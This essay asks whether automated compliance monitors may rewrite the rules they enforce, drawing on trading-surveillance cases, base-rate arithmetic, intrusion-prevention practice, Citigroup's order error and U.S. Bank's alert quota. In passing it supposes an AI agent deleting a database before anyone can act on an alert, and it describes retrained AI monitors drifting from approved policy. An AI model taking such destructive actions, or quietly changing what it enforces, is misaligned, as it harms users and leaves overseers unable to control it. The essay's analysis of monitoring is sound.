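# Should automated compliance monitors be allowed to rewrite the rules they enforce?

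## What a compliance monitor does and which of its rules can change

A compliance monitor is a system that checks activity against rules and reports or stops violations. Banks use monitors to check trades and payments, security teams to check network traffic, and companies with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to check what the agents do. People usually write and change the rules, but some monitors now adjust their own settings, and some can write new rules. Whether to allow this depends a good deal on which rule is changing, because what looks like one rule in a monitor is usually several layers of rules.

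### One alert, five layers

*Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, describes a company, "Firm B", that built a monitor to catch insider dealing in corporate bonds. Insider dealing is trading on price-sensitive information that the public does not have. Somebody who knows that good news is coming will buy before it arrives and the price jumps, so the monitor raised an alert if the price moved by at least X% within a set period after a trade. A person then reviewed the alert, taking account of any news.

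The top layer is the obligation, which is the law, regulation or policy that the monitor exists to uphold. In this example, it is the ban on insider dealing and the duty of firms under the UK's Market Abuse Regulation to identify and report possible abuse. The regulation requires arrangements that are effective and in proportion to the firm's business, but leaves the firm to work out what those are, including the value of X.

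The firm does so in its policy, the second layer, which settles matters such as which desks and clients to watch and what trading counts as suspicious. The third layer is the detection rule, the test the monitor runs to find breaches of the obligation. In this case the test is whether a trade was followed, within a set number of days, by a large enough price move. The threshold is the value above which the monitor acts, here X. The last layer is the response, which is what happens after a positive test. At Firm B the response was a review and, for some alerts, a formal suspicious transaction report to the FCA.

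This report separates the threshold from the detection rule because the same rule can work well with one threshold and badly with another. In *Market Watch 69*, the FCA criticised firms that used one setting for everything they traded, since the size of price move worth reviewing is usually quite different for a government bond than for a small company's shares. Firms can't just copy a competitor's threshold either. According to Markets Media's *A closer look at effective surveillance*, each firm has to make its own judgment and be able to show how and why it set each parameter.

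The fault in Firm B's monitor was in its code, not in X. The monitor could produce an alert only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday, the price rose by X+3% on Wednesday, and nobody at the firm traded that bond on Wednesday, the monitor produced no alert. The fault made no difference for bonds that change hands every day, so the monitor kept producing a reasonable number of alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator. This is partly why the fault lasted for years. The firm discovered it only when its trading staff raised a concern and the compliance team looked for the matching alert and found none.

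If that client did have inside information, the silence was a false negative, a breach that the monitor misses. A false positive is permitted activity that the monitor treats as a breach, such as a pension fund's routine purchase of a bond two days before its price happens to jump. Both are errors when measured against the legal obligation, even though Firm B's monitor did exactly what its code specified. Hulstijn, in *Evidence-based compliance engineering*, similarly distinguishes conformance (the system satisfies its formal tests) from compliance (the organisation satisfies the law). Hulstijn also studied Dutch companies that had failed to report unusual transactions, and judged that mistakes in turning the legal indicators into tests appeared to matter more than mistakes in running the tests.

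### Alerting, blocking, tuning and rewriting

A monitor can have four powers over these layers. Alerting means sending a report to a person without interfering with the activity. Firm B's monitor did only this, and it could hardly have done more, because the trade is over by the time the price has moved. Blocking means automatically stopping an activity under the existing rules. For example, trading firms often keep a list of securities that their staff may not trade, and a system that refuses an order for a bond on the list is blocking.

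Tuning a detection rule means changing its thresholds, filters or exceptions without changing its logic, such as raising X from 5 to 7 or filtering out trades below £10,000. Rewriting means adding, removing or changing the logic itself. Firm B would have been rewriting its rule if it had decided that an alert needed a news story as well as a price move. Repairing the faulty condition would also have been rewriting.

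Blocking applies a rule, while tuning and rewriting change one, and a monitor may have either power without the other. Trusting a monitor to rewrite rules therefore doesn't mean we already trust it to block. A payment filter can stop thousands of transfers a day using a list that only people can edit. A surveillance system can reset its own parameters every night without ever stopping a trade. Something close to this second system is already on sale. TradingHub, a vendor in this market, recommends "self-calibrating" systems that use price moves, volatility and market trends to work out how far back to look for suspicious trades.

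Whether such a system changes its rules depends on what the firm approved. Suppose the compliance team approved the formula "three times the bond's normal daily move" for X. The value of X will change each day, but the rule will stay the same because the formula is the rule. If the monitor can also decide to raise the multiplier from three to four, it is tuning the rule.

There is also a gap between thinking of a change and making it happen. Change authority is the power to make a new threshold or rule take effect. A monitor might calculate that X ought to be 7 and write out the whole amendment, but if the amendment then waits for a compliance officer to accept it, the officer has the change authority and the monitor has none. If the new value goes live at midnight without anybody's approval, the monitor has it, whatever the firm's organisation chart looks like. (Separation of duties, the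 practice of dividing a task so that nobody both makes a change and approves it, relies on keeping these two steps apart.)

### Why a detection rule is already an interpretation

One could reply that most of this worry applies to the upper layers, because lawmakers and managers make the judgments and the detection rule is just a copy of them in code. If so, letting a machine rewrite the rule would be a technical matter, a bit like letting it tidy a spreadsheet.

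Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested roughly this idea in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a paper they presented in 2013. They chose the speed limit, which looks like the easiest law to automate. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working independently, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and they had two weeks. They also had a file with the speed limit along the route, so they didn't have to guess the car's speed or the limit.

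Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that each group received different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second also worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a third received that specification along with a spoken briefing on it.

Some programs issued no tickets for the drive, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of the difference depends on whether a driver who stays over the limit for two minutes, while a sensor takes continuous readings, has committed one offence or a hundred. Traffic law never had to settle this, because a police officer with a speed gun gets one reading per car. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow some tolerance, as officers usually do. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)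 describes this as a choice between the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and its intent, which would let minor ones go.

The experiment is limited evidence about compliance monitors. The programmers were students with no legal training, and the range covers programs written under different instructions, which may account for some of the spread. A bank's compliance department would presumably catch a program that issues a hundred tickets for one stretch of road. Still, it's hard to see how any of the 52 programmers could have avoided choosing how to count offences. The speed limit alone doesn't determine how many offences a drive contains, and someone has to decide that before the code will run.

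Legal training does not solve the problem either. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants separately convert the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The average similarity between their rules was 4.27%. In a second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before coding separately again, and the similarity rose to 57.64%. The second week used different sections of the Act and there were only three coders, so I would not rely on the exact size of the improvement. Even after the meeting, the coders made different choices that a lawyer needed to evaluate. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) adds that only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and only for provisions that come up in a dispute. Most detection rules will therefore never have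 an official interpretation to be checked against.

Mistakes at this layer can be very expensive. Witt and colleagues point to Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find people whom the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare. Because the system contained legal errors, the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and the class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The fault was in the test that stood in for welfare law, which had not changed.

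Setting a threshold takes the same kind of judgment on a smaller scale. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) note in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that red-light cameras often give drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Someone chose the length of that period, and whoever can change it decides which drivers get a ticket.

### Three hard cases

The definitions so far work nicely when a person opens a settings page and edits X. Real changes are often messier.

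Suppose a firm buys its surveillance system from a software company, and the company ships an update that makes the insider-dealing alert require a news story as well as a price move. The firm's policy and X stay the same, but this is rewriting by the definition above because the logic has changed. If the update installs itself, the vendor held the change authority, perhaps without either side thinking of it that way. If the firm has to click "accept", the authority is formally the firm's, though approval from someone who has not tested the new version is a weak check. Robohub's report on the speeding experiment cautions against leaving the coding of law to third parties, because small details turned out to need a decision by someone with rule-making authority.

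The FCA's newsletter describes a similar real case in which missing data, rather than a rule change, stopped the alerts. Firm A bought a system whose insider-dealing alert needed both a price move and news. Nobody noticed that the news feed was off, and the system produced no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The rule was fine, and nobody tuned or rewrote anything after the system went live. So the four powers do not cover everything that can alter what a monitor enforces, and a firm that locks down its rules but ignores its data can still fail to enforce them.

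Now suppose that a large client complains about constant questions, and the firm adds an exception so that its trades no longer raise alerts. This is tuning, by definition, because the logic of the rule stays in place for everyone else. And yet the client can now trade on inside information without this monitor ever noticing, which is a bigger hole than most rewriting would leave. The ban on insider dealing has no exception for good customers. In effect the firm has changed its policy, and arguably cut into the obligation, through a settings page. (After the speeding experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Everyone said no, apart from one who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.)

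I take this to mean that the difference between tuning and rewriting describes how someone made a change, and is a poor guide to how much the change matters. For example, setting X to 1,000% counts as tuning, but it would switch off the whole rule.

The retrained model is the hardest of the three. Suppose the firm replaces its price-move test with an AI model that reads each trade alongside the written policy and gives it a suspicion score, with an alert at 80 or above. A year later the firm retrains the model on recent cases. The policy and the threshold are unchanged, but some trades that used to score 85 now score 60. The detection rule is the test that the monitor runs, and in this system the test is inside the model. Retraining that changes how the model decides therefore rewrites the rule, even if nobody can identify a specific line that changed.

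There is some evidence that competent models can read the same written policy and reach different decisions, which makes the case against letting monitors rewrite their rules weaker than it would otherwise be. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine AI models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical decision trees, then used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least some cases. Pairs with closely matching structures were hardly any less likely to disagree, so a reviewer who sees that two versions look similar learns little about whether they give the same answers.

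One disagreement was over a police system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees classified it as a prohibited practice under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and four did not. The trees differed on an exception for law enforcement, which half applied to any police use and half only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read the exception differently from each other, so the split was not simply one side's mistake.

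The study compared nine different models, not one model before and after retraining, so it doesn't show how far a typical retraining moves the decisions, which might be very little. The models also saw only the text of each provision, without the guidance a lawyer would look up, and more context would probably have narrowed the gaps. But the study gives reason to doubt that an unchanged policy means unchanged enforcement. If the decisions shift gradually over several retrainings without anyone deciding to allow it, the result is policy drift, a growing difference between what people approved the monitor to enforce and what it enforces.

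A vendor, a programmer, a client manager or a training run can each change what the Market Abuse Regulation amounts to in practice, even though nobody is proposing that a surveillance system should amend the regulation itself. They make these changes several layers below the regulation, often without anyone having deliberately given them the power to do so. The question is therefore who or what should have authority to change each layer: the obligation, the policy, the detection rule, the threshold and the response.

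## When a monitor should alert and when it should block

The response is the best of the five layers to start with because it determines how much damage a bad change can do. A badly set threshold wastes reviewers' time or lets breaches through if the monitor only sends alerts, but if the monitor blocks, it can also stop thousands of customers from paying their rent. So it helps to know when a monitor should be able to block anything before asking whether it may change its own rules. That depends partly on how often its alerts are right, which is usually far less than people expect.

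### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are breaches. If it catches 99% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted events, it will produce 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false positives. Only 0.98% of the 10,098 alerts sent to reviewers will be correct.

Most people guess a much higher number because they forget how rare breaches are. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper introduces the fallacy with a medical test that has the same rates as the monitor above. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

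In general, if b is the share of events that are breaches, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

When breaches are very rare, the share of alerts that are real breaches depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Catching every breach would raise that share only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%.

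Axelsson's harsher network example assumed a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the office's one security officer would get around 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the officer to have stopped caring about alarms at that rate. That was partly guesswork, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security and Axelsson relied on research from places like power stations and paper mills.

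An event that raises no alert, on the other hand, is almost certainly permitted. In the first example, only one of the 989,902 such events is a breach. But this would be nearly as true if the monitor were switched off, because 99.99% of all events are permitted. This may help explain how the FCA's Firm A ran for years with a dead news feed without anybody finding the lack of alerts suspicious.

### A rule for blocking

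One could conclude that a monitor whose alerts are 99% wrong should never block anything. This doesn't follow, because a breach may cost much more than a mistaken block, and a person may arrive too late to prevent it. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that a flagged event really is a breach.
- H is the harm that a breach does if nobody stops it.
- C is the cost of blocking something permitted.
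- d is the share of H that happens before a person can act on an alert.

If the monitor blocks, it prevents the harm from real breaches but pays C whenever the event was permitted, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C. If it only alerts, permitted events carry on as normal, but a real breach does d·H of damage before somebody steps in. The expected cost is d·p·H. The monitor should therefore block when

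d·p·H > (1 − p)·C

which is the same as p > C / (C + d·H).

Suppose a wrong block costs £1,000 and a breach costs £99,000. If all the harm happens before a person can react (d = 1), the monitor should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being a breach (1,000 / 100,000). If a person can usually step in after a tenth of the harm has happened (d = 0.1), the cut-off rises to about 9.2% (1,000 / 10,900).

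The p in this formula is the share of alerts that are right, and it is easy to use the 99% detection rate by mistake. The monitor in the first example has a p of 0.98%, so it should not block even when d = 1. Blocking everything it flags would cost 9,999 × £1,000, or just under £10 million, to prevent £9.8 million of harm. Better accuracy changes the answer:

| False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are right | Block if d = 1? | Block if d = 0.1? |
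|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98% | No, narrowly | No |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | Yes | No, narrowly |
| 0.01% | about 50% | Yes | Yes |

The better choice between alerting and blocking can also change even if the monitor stays the same. If breaches become ten times as common, the share of correct alerts in the first row rises from 0.98% to about 9%, and blocking becomes worthwhile at d = 1. A firm that worked this out only at launch may have the wrong response a year later.

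*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes much the same dilemma in network security. Acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding when to respond, which are more elaborate than a single cut-off.

The simple rule assumes that reviewers always judge alerts correctly. Suppose instead that they wrongly dismiss half the real breaches. Those breaches do their full harm, so the effective value of d rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the cut-off falls from 9.2% to 1.8%. Reviewing 10,098 alerts at ten minutes each also takes about 1,700 hours, and breaches continue while their alerts wait in the queue. Many false positives therefore make both alerting worse (d goes up) and blocking worse (p is low), which is why firms put so much effort into reducing them, even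 though doing so can change what they enforce.

The rule also assumes that a block can still prevent harm, so H should count only the harm that a block could still prevent. For a monitor like Firm B's, which checks trades after they are made, H is close to zero.

### Reversible mistakes, and who pays for them

Much of the argument over blocking is about whether somebody can undo a mistaken block. A bank that refuses a payment might make the customer lose a house purchase. If it holds the payment for an hour while somebody phones the customer, the cost may be a few pounds' worth of annoyance. If C is £10 rather than £1,000, the cut-off at d = 1 drops from 1% to about 0.01%. In this example, making the block gentler helps more than making the monitor ten times as accurate. The monitor whose alerts were 99% wrong should now stop everything it flags, because £100,000 of delays would prevent £9.8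 million of harm.

Holding a payment does little harm only if a person reviews it quickly. With 10,098 payments in the queue, a one-hour hold becomes a week-long one, which for many customers has the same effect as a refusal.

Harm can also be irreversible. A bank may never recover money that has reached a fraudster's account, and nobody can make a leaked file secret again. An AI agent can delete a database before a person can open the alert. In these cases d is close to 1, and a monitor that only alerts mostly records harm instead of preventing it.

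The person who sets the threshold often bears neither cost. Suppose a wrong block costs a customer £1,000 but costs the bank only £20 in complaint handling. A bank that counts only its own losses will use a cut-off of 0.02% rather than 1%, and will block far too much. A firm will block too little when most of the harm falls on strangers. If it would bear only £5,000 of a £99,000 harm, it will wait until p reaches about 17%, even when a short delay matters. H and C therefore have to include everybody's losses, but a firm has little reason to count other people's unless a regulator makes it.

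A bank's average error rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Someone who sends money to family abroad every week may be wrongly blocked by the same rule each time, and will reasonably object even if the average is low.

### How network security moves from alerts to blocks

Network security teams have faced this choice for decades. An intrusion detection system reports suspected attacks, and an intrusion prevention system can also stop them. The two are often the same product with its prevention features turned on or off, as Scarfone and Mell (2007) noted in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

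They recommended that organisations start with a few sensors and leave prevention off, because a new system is likely to produce many false positives until somebody adjusts it to the local network. Some products also had a simulation mode, which blocked nothing but recorded when the system would have done so, so that a team could count the wrong blocks before turning prevention on.

Scarfone and Mell's 2007 guide is best read as a historical document. It is still NIST's final edition, but only because nothing has replaced it. NIST released a draft revision in 2012, never finished it and later retired it. In July 2022, NIST explained that the comments on the draft no longer fitted current technologies or threats, and promised to announce any work on new guidance.

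Current practice still follows the same order. *Mastering Intrusion Prevention Systems* (Quintero, 2026), a training session for customers of the network equipment maker Cisco, recommends detection mode for the initial deployment, where the system raises alerts but blocks nothing. It advises customers to switch to prevention only after testing their policy in detection mode.

They also have to choose how many rules to run. Cisco's smallest ready-made policy has about 600 active rules and prioritizes keeping traffic moving over security. The most popular has about 10,000, and the largest has over 42,000, which Cisco advises customers to review and test before using on a live network. The software can then identify the machines and programs on the local network and suggest which rules to switch on or off, since an attack on a program that nobody in the office runs is not worth an alert.

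Administrators can review these suggestions before applying them, though Quintero also recommended scheduled jobs to keep them up to date. Switching whole rules on and off counts as rewriting under the definitions above. If a scheduled job applies the new set without review, the software has change authority over some of its own rules.

After testing, it makes sense to start blocking with the most reliable rules. Quintero did not put it this way, but it follows from the cut-off, because p differs from rule to rule. Suppose one rule, which matches the exact code of a known attack, produced 60 of the 10,098 alerts in the first example, and 50 of those were right. That is 83%, well above the 9.2% cut-off. The other rules were right in 49 of 10,038 alerts, or about 0.5%. The team should block on the first rule and keep the rest as alerts, even though the monitor as a whole looked too inaccurate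 to block anything. Products have long allowed this, since administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert.

Some old evidence indicates which rules these are likely to be. Axelsson compared published test results and found that systems designed to detect unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates far above what the office example required, while some systems designed to detect known attacks came close to the required rate. The tests are more than 25 years old and mostly used small or simulated datasets, so the gap may well be different now. Cisco still seems cautious about its newer methods, since it leaves its neural-network detector for unfamiliar attacks off by default in every ready-made policy except the largest.

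A monitor can also inspect a case more closely before acting on it. Cisco's firewalls can score the risk of each encrypted connection without decrypting it. By Quintero's figures, the firewall lets the roughly 96% of connections that are low risk pass without decryption, decrypts and inspects the 3.4% in the middle, and blocks the riskiest 0.6% outright. The extra inspection uses computing power and reduces privacy somewhat, but it should place many uncertain cases clearly above or below the cut-off.

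### When the monitor itself breaks

A monitor that can block sits in the path of the activity, so somebody has to decide whether a crash should let everything through unchecked (failing open) or stop everything (failing closed).

Quintero described two ways of failing open. With hardware bypass, traffic keeps flowing through the device after a crash or a power cut. With a software version, traffic passes without inspection when the inspection engine is down or too busy. When the engine recovers, it picks up the existing connections partway through.

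The blocking rule gives a rough guide to whether a system should fail open or closed. With the monitor down, nobody knows which events are suspicious, so p falls to the base rate, which was 1 in 10,000 in the example. That is far below the 1% cut-off, so the system should fail open. Failing closed would make sense only if a breach cost about 10,000 times as much as a wrong stop, or roughly £10 million against £1,000. That might be true of a payment system that moves billions, but probably not of an office's web browsing.

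But this assumes the crash happens by chance. If an attacker can overload the inspection engine, a crash is evidence of an attack, and p is no longer the base rate. A monitor that fails open when overloaded gives attackers a reason to overload it. Blocking every connection at once may also do more harm than the combined harm of blocking each one separately, since a hospital that loses its whole network is in much worse trouble than one that loses the same connections one at a time.

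### What trading law requires

Regulators have already made some of these choices for firms that trade by algorithm. The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Article 13, which covers market manipulation, requires automated alerts but does not require the system to stop any trade. A firm's system must monitor all its orders and trades, including those of its clients, and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Staff then check the alerts against the firm's other trading and pass suspicious cases to the compliance team, which decides whether to report them to the regulator.

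Article 15 requires controls that block orders before they reach the market. A price collar automatically blocks or cancels an order outside a set price range, such as an offer to sell a £10 share for £1. Firms must also cap the value and size of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Another control counts how many times an automated strategy has run. When the count reaches a set limit, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

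The difference fits the blocking rule fairly well. Manipulation usually depends on intent, and it may take a whole day's orders to see a pattern, so p is low for any single order. An order at a tenth of the market price is very likely a mistake, can do its damage in under a second, and is easy to resend if it was intended.

Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. An override differs from tuning because the next order faces the same limit. Under the execution limit, the system may stop trading by itself, but a person must restart it.

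Article 16 adds a faster alert, which must warn staff of possible disorderly trading within five seconds. Both the trader and an independent risk team must be watching. The five-second limit can't cover the time a person then takes to understand the alert.

Firms do not always meet these standards. The FCA's latest review of algorithmic trading controls, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys dates to August 2025, covered ten firms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their duties but had weaknesses in areas including testing and market-abuse surveillance.

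### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, which created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. A price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked about right. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

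Traders could override the order system's "soft" blocks but not its "hard" ones. A soft block is in effect an alert that pauses the order, and in this case the alert went to the person who had just made the mistake.

A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, and the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, so the trader could dismiss them all unread with one click on "Override soft warnings", and did so. The warning that compared the whole basket with a $100 million limit would have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing prices, could not show the basket's size.

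A second box then appeared with the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" on that too, so the first pop-up's bad design doesn't fully explain what happened.

The hard blocks held. They stopped any order for a single share worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Further automatic controls stopped or suspended other orders after they reached the trading system:

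| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended during the sale | 242 | $163bn |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Because the trading algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, the firm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled, about 14 minutes after the first pop-up. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA then fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

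Alerts to other staff did not help much either. In six seconds the system sent 284 alerts, one for each large order, to a desk covering for colleagues on leave, and nobody there escalated them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen. The alerts arrived almost at once, but d depends on when somebody acts, and nobody acted on them in time.

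Missing data also had opposite effects on two of the controls. The warning about the basket's total failed open, since the trader could dismiss it even though the system lacked the data to determine the basket's size. Later in the process, the trading system rejected seven orders worth $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, which is closer to failing closed. The second response looks much better here, though on a normal day it would also stop genuine orders whenever a data feed dropped out.

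Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

Turning the $100 million warning into a block would have stopped it too, but would probably also have blocked many genuine trades. The client trade that the desk was hedging that morning was worth over $1 billion, so a genuine basket of more than $100 million can't have been very unusual. At $100 million, p is low and a warning makes sense. It is much higher at $4 billion and almost 1 at $444 billion. It therefore makes sense to alert at the lower limit and block at the higher one. Citigroup added the $4 billion block 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

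EU supervisors have since taken a similar position. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance on algorithmic trading that drew on a review of firms' controls. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says the review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. According to CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended.

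Even a hard block's effectiveness depends on who can change its limit. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. When the error happened, the control suspended only eight orders. The firm's policy also required equity derivatives traders to get someone else's approval before changing a maximum-size setting in another system. The PRA found that they had changed it 985 times in about a year without that approval, so in practice they controlled the limit themselves.

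## How reducing false alarms changes what is enforced

People often change a threshold because too many of the alerts are false, as is usual when breaches are rare. Staff who have to close the false alerts understandably ask for a higher threshold. Raising it reduces the number of alerts, and a larger share of those that remain are usually right, but some breaches that used to raise an alert no longer do.

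### A higher threshold works like a permission

Suppose a bank's monitor gives each account a monthly score from 0 to 100 for how unusual its activity is, and an investigator reviews every account that scores 70 or more. The bank then raises the threshold to 80, without changing its written policy and with no change in the law. An investigator no longer reviews an account that scores 75 every month, so as far as the customer can tell, the bank has changed what it allows.

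Banks in the US must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves, for example, the proceeds of crime. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision against U.S. Bank by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes this duty. The duty has no exception for accounts that score below 80. In practice, though, a bank often becomes suspicious because an investigator has looked at an account, and the threshold determines which accounts investigators look at.

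Raising the alert threshold only partly permits the transactions that are no longer flagged. The police can still prosecute the customer, branch staff can still report something odd, and a regulator can fine the bank years later. Raising the threshold may also be the right decision. Long queues delay the review of real breaches, so a bank that stops reviewing the least promising alerts may well find more crime overall. But this is a policy choice, and somebody should have to argue for it openly rather than just change a setting.

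Some improvements avoid most of this trade-off. If the bank learns that an account belongs to a supermarket, it can stop treating nightly cash deposits as strange, and the score becomes better at separating suspicious accounts from ordinary ones. Moving the threshold along the same score can't do this, because it removes false positives only by removing everything else in the same range. (Even the supermarket fix has a cost, since somebody with dirty cash can buy a supermarket.)

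### Why the monitor never finds out what it missed

An investigator decides whether an alert was right, and the monitor can use that decision to set its next threshold. Without an alert there is usually no investigation, so nobody records whether there was a breach. The monitor therefore learns only from the cases it flagged, a problem known as selective feedback. Similarly, lenders find out whether the people they lent to repay, but not whether the people they turned away would have.

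The missing cases are the ones that scored below the threshold, so raising it also removes the evidence that could have shown the increase was a mistake. Their absence would matter less if they were a random sample.

For example, suppose a monitor produces these alerts every month:

| Score | Alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 80–89 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 90–100 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

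Overall, 28 of the 350 alerts are true, or 8%. The bank lets the monitor tune itself with a single instruction to drop the lowest band still in use at the end of each month if under 5% of that band's alerts were true. After the first month the monitor drops the 70s, and the share of true alerts doubles to 16% (24 of 150). After the second it drops the 80s, and the share reaches 40% (20 of 50). Then it stops, because the top band is well above the 5% cutoff.

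Investigators now have 86% fewer alerts to review, and the alerts are correct five times as often, but 8 of the 28 breaches go unnoticed every month. A monthly report would show the improvement but not the missed breaches. It would show that the monitor catches 100% of known breaches, because the only known breaches are the ones it caught. The monitor actually catches at most 71% of all breaches, and fewer if some always scored under 70.

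Breaches can also rise sharply without changing the report. Suppose money launderers work out which payments don't trigger alerts, and breaches in the two dropped bands rise from 8 a month to 80, split evenly. About 17% of the cases in the 70s and 29% of those in the 80s would then be breaches. Both bands would pass the 5% test, but the monitor never runs it on them again because they no longer produce alerts. The report would still show 50 alerts, of which 20 are true. A statistical test for drift that used only the alerts would also miss the change.

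Whether the 5% rule is a sensible way to save money depends on what finding a breach is worth. If each review costs £50, the bank pays £2,500 for every breach it finds in the 70s (200 × £50 / 4), £1,250 in the 80s and £125 in the top band. A 5% cut-off makes sense only if finding a breach is worth about £1,000 (£50 / 0.05), and somebody could choose 5% without considering that figure. £1,000 might be too high for a paperwork offence, but if a breach does £99,000 of preventable harm, the bank should keep all three bands.

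The width of the bands also affects which breaches stay visible, though whoever chose it may have thought of it as formatting. If the bank had used a single band from 80 to 100, 24 of the band's 150 alerts would have been true, so the monitor would have kept the band and four of the eight lost breaches would still be visible.

The usual remedy is below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of an alert to see what the threshold misses. In the original example, 300 cases a month fall in the dropped bands and 8 of them are breaches. If investigators review 20 of the 300 at random, they will find no breaches about 57% of the time. This falls to about 23% with 50 reviews and about 4% with 100. Finding no breaches in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is safe, while finding many is much stronger evidence that it is unsafe.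 A bank can get stronger evidence by combining several months of samples.

The bank also has to do something about what it finds.

### U.S. Bank's monthly quota

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the US, started using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), a SearchSpace tool called Security Blanket scored activity each month for how unusual it was, added up the scores and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. The bank also ran 22 "queries", or detection rules for particular signs of suspicious activity.

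The bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than picking a score that was worrying enough to investigate and reviewing everything above it. The software vendor had recommended using a fixed number, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company agreed was accurate. The bank cut the quota from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also capped the alerts from the six queries that usually produced the most.

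A quota makes the threshold depend on how other accounts behave. An account with a high score raised no alert if 500 others scored higher that month. If money laundering at the bank had doubled, Security Blanket would have produced the same number of alerts, and a launderer's account would have needed a higher score to trigger one.

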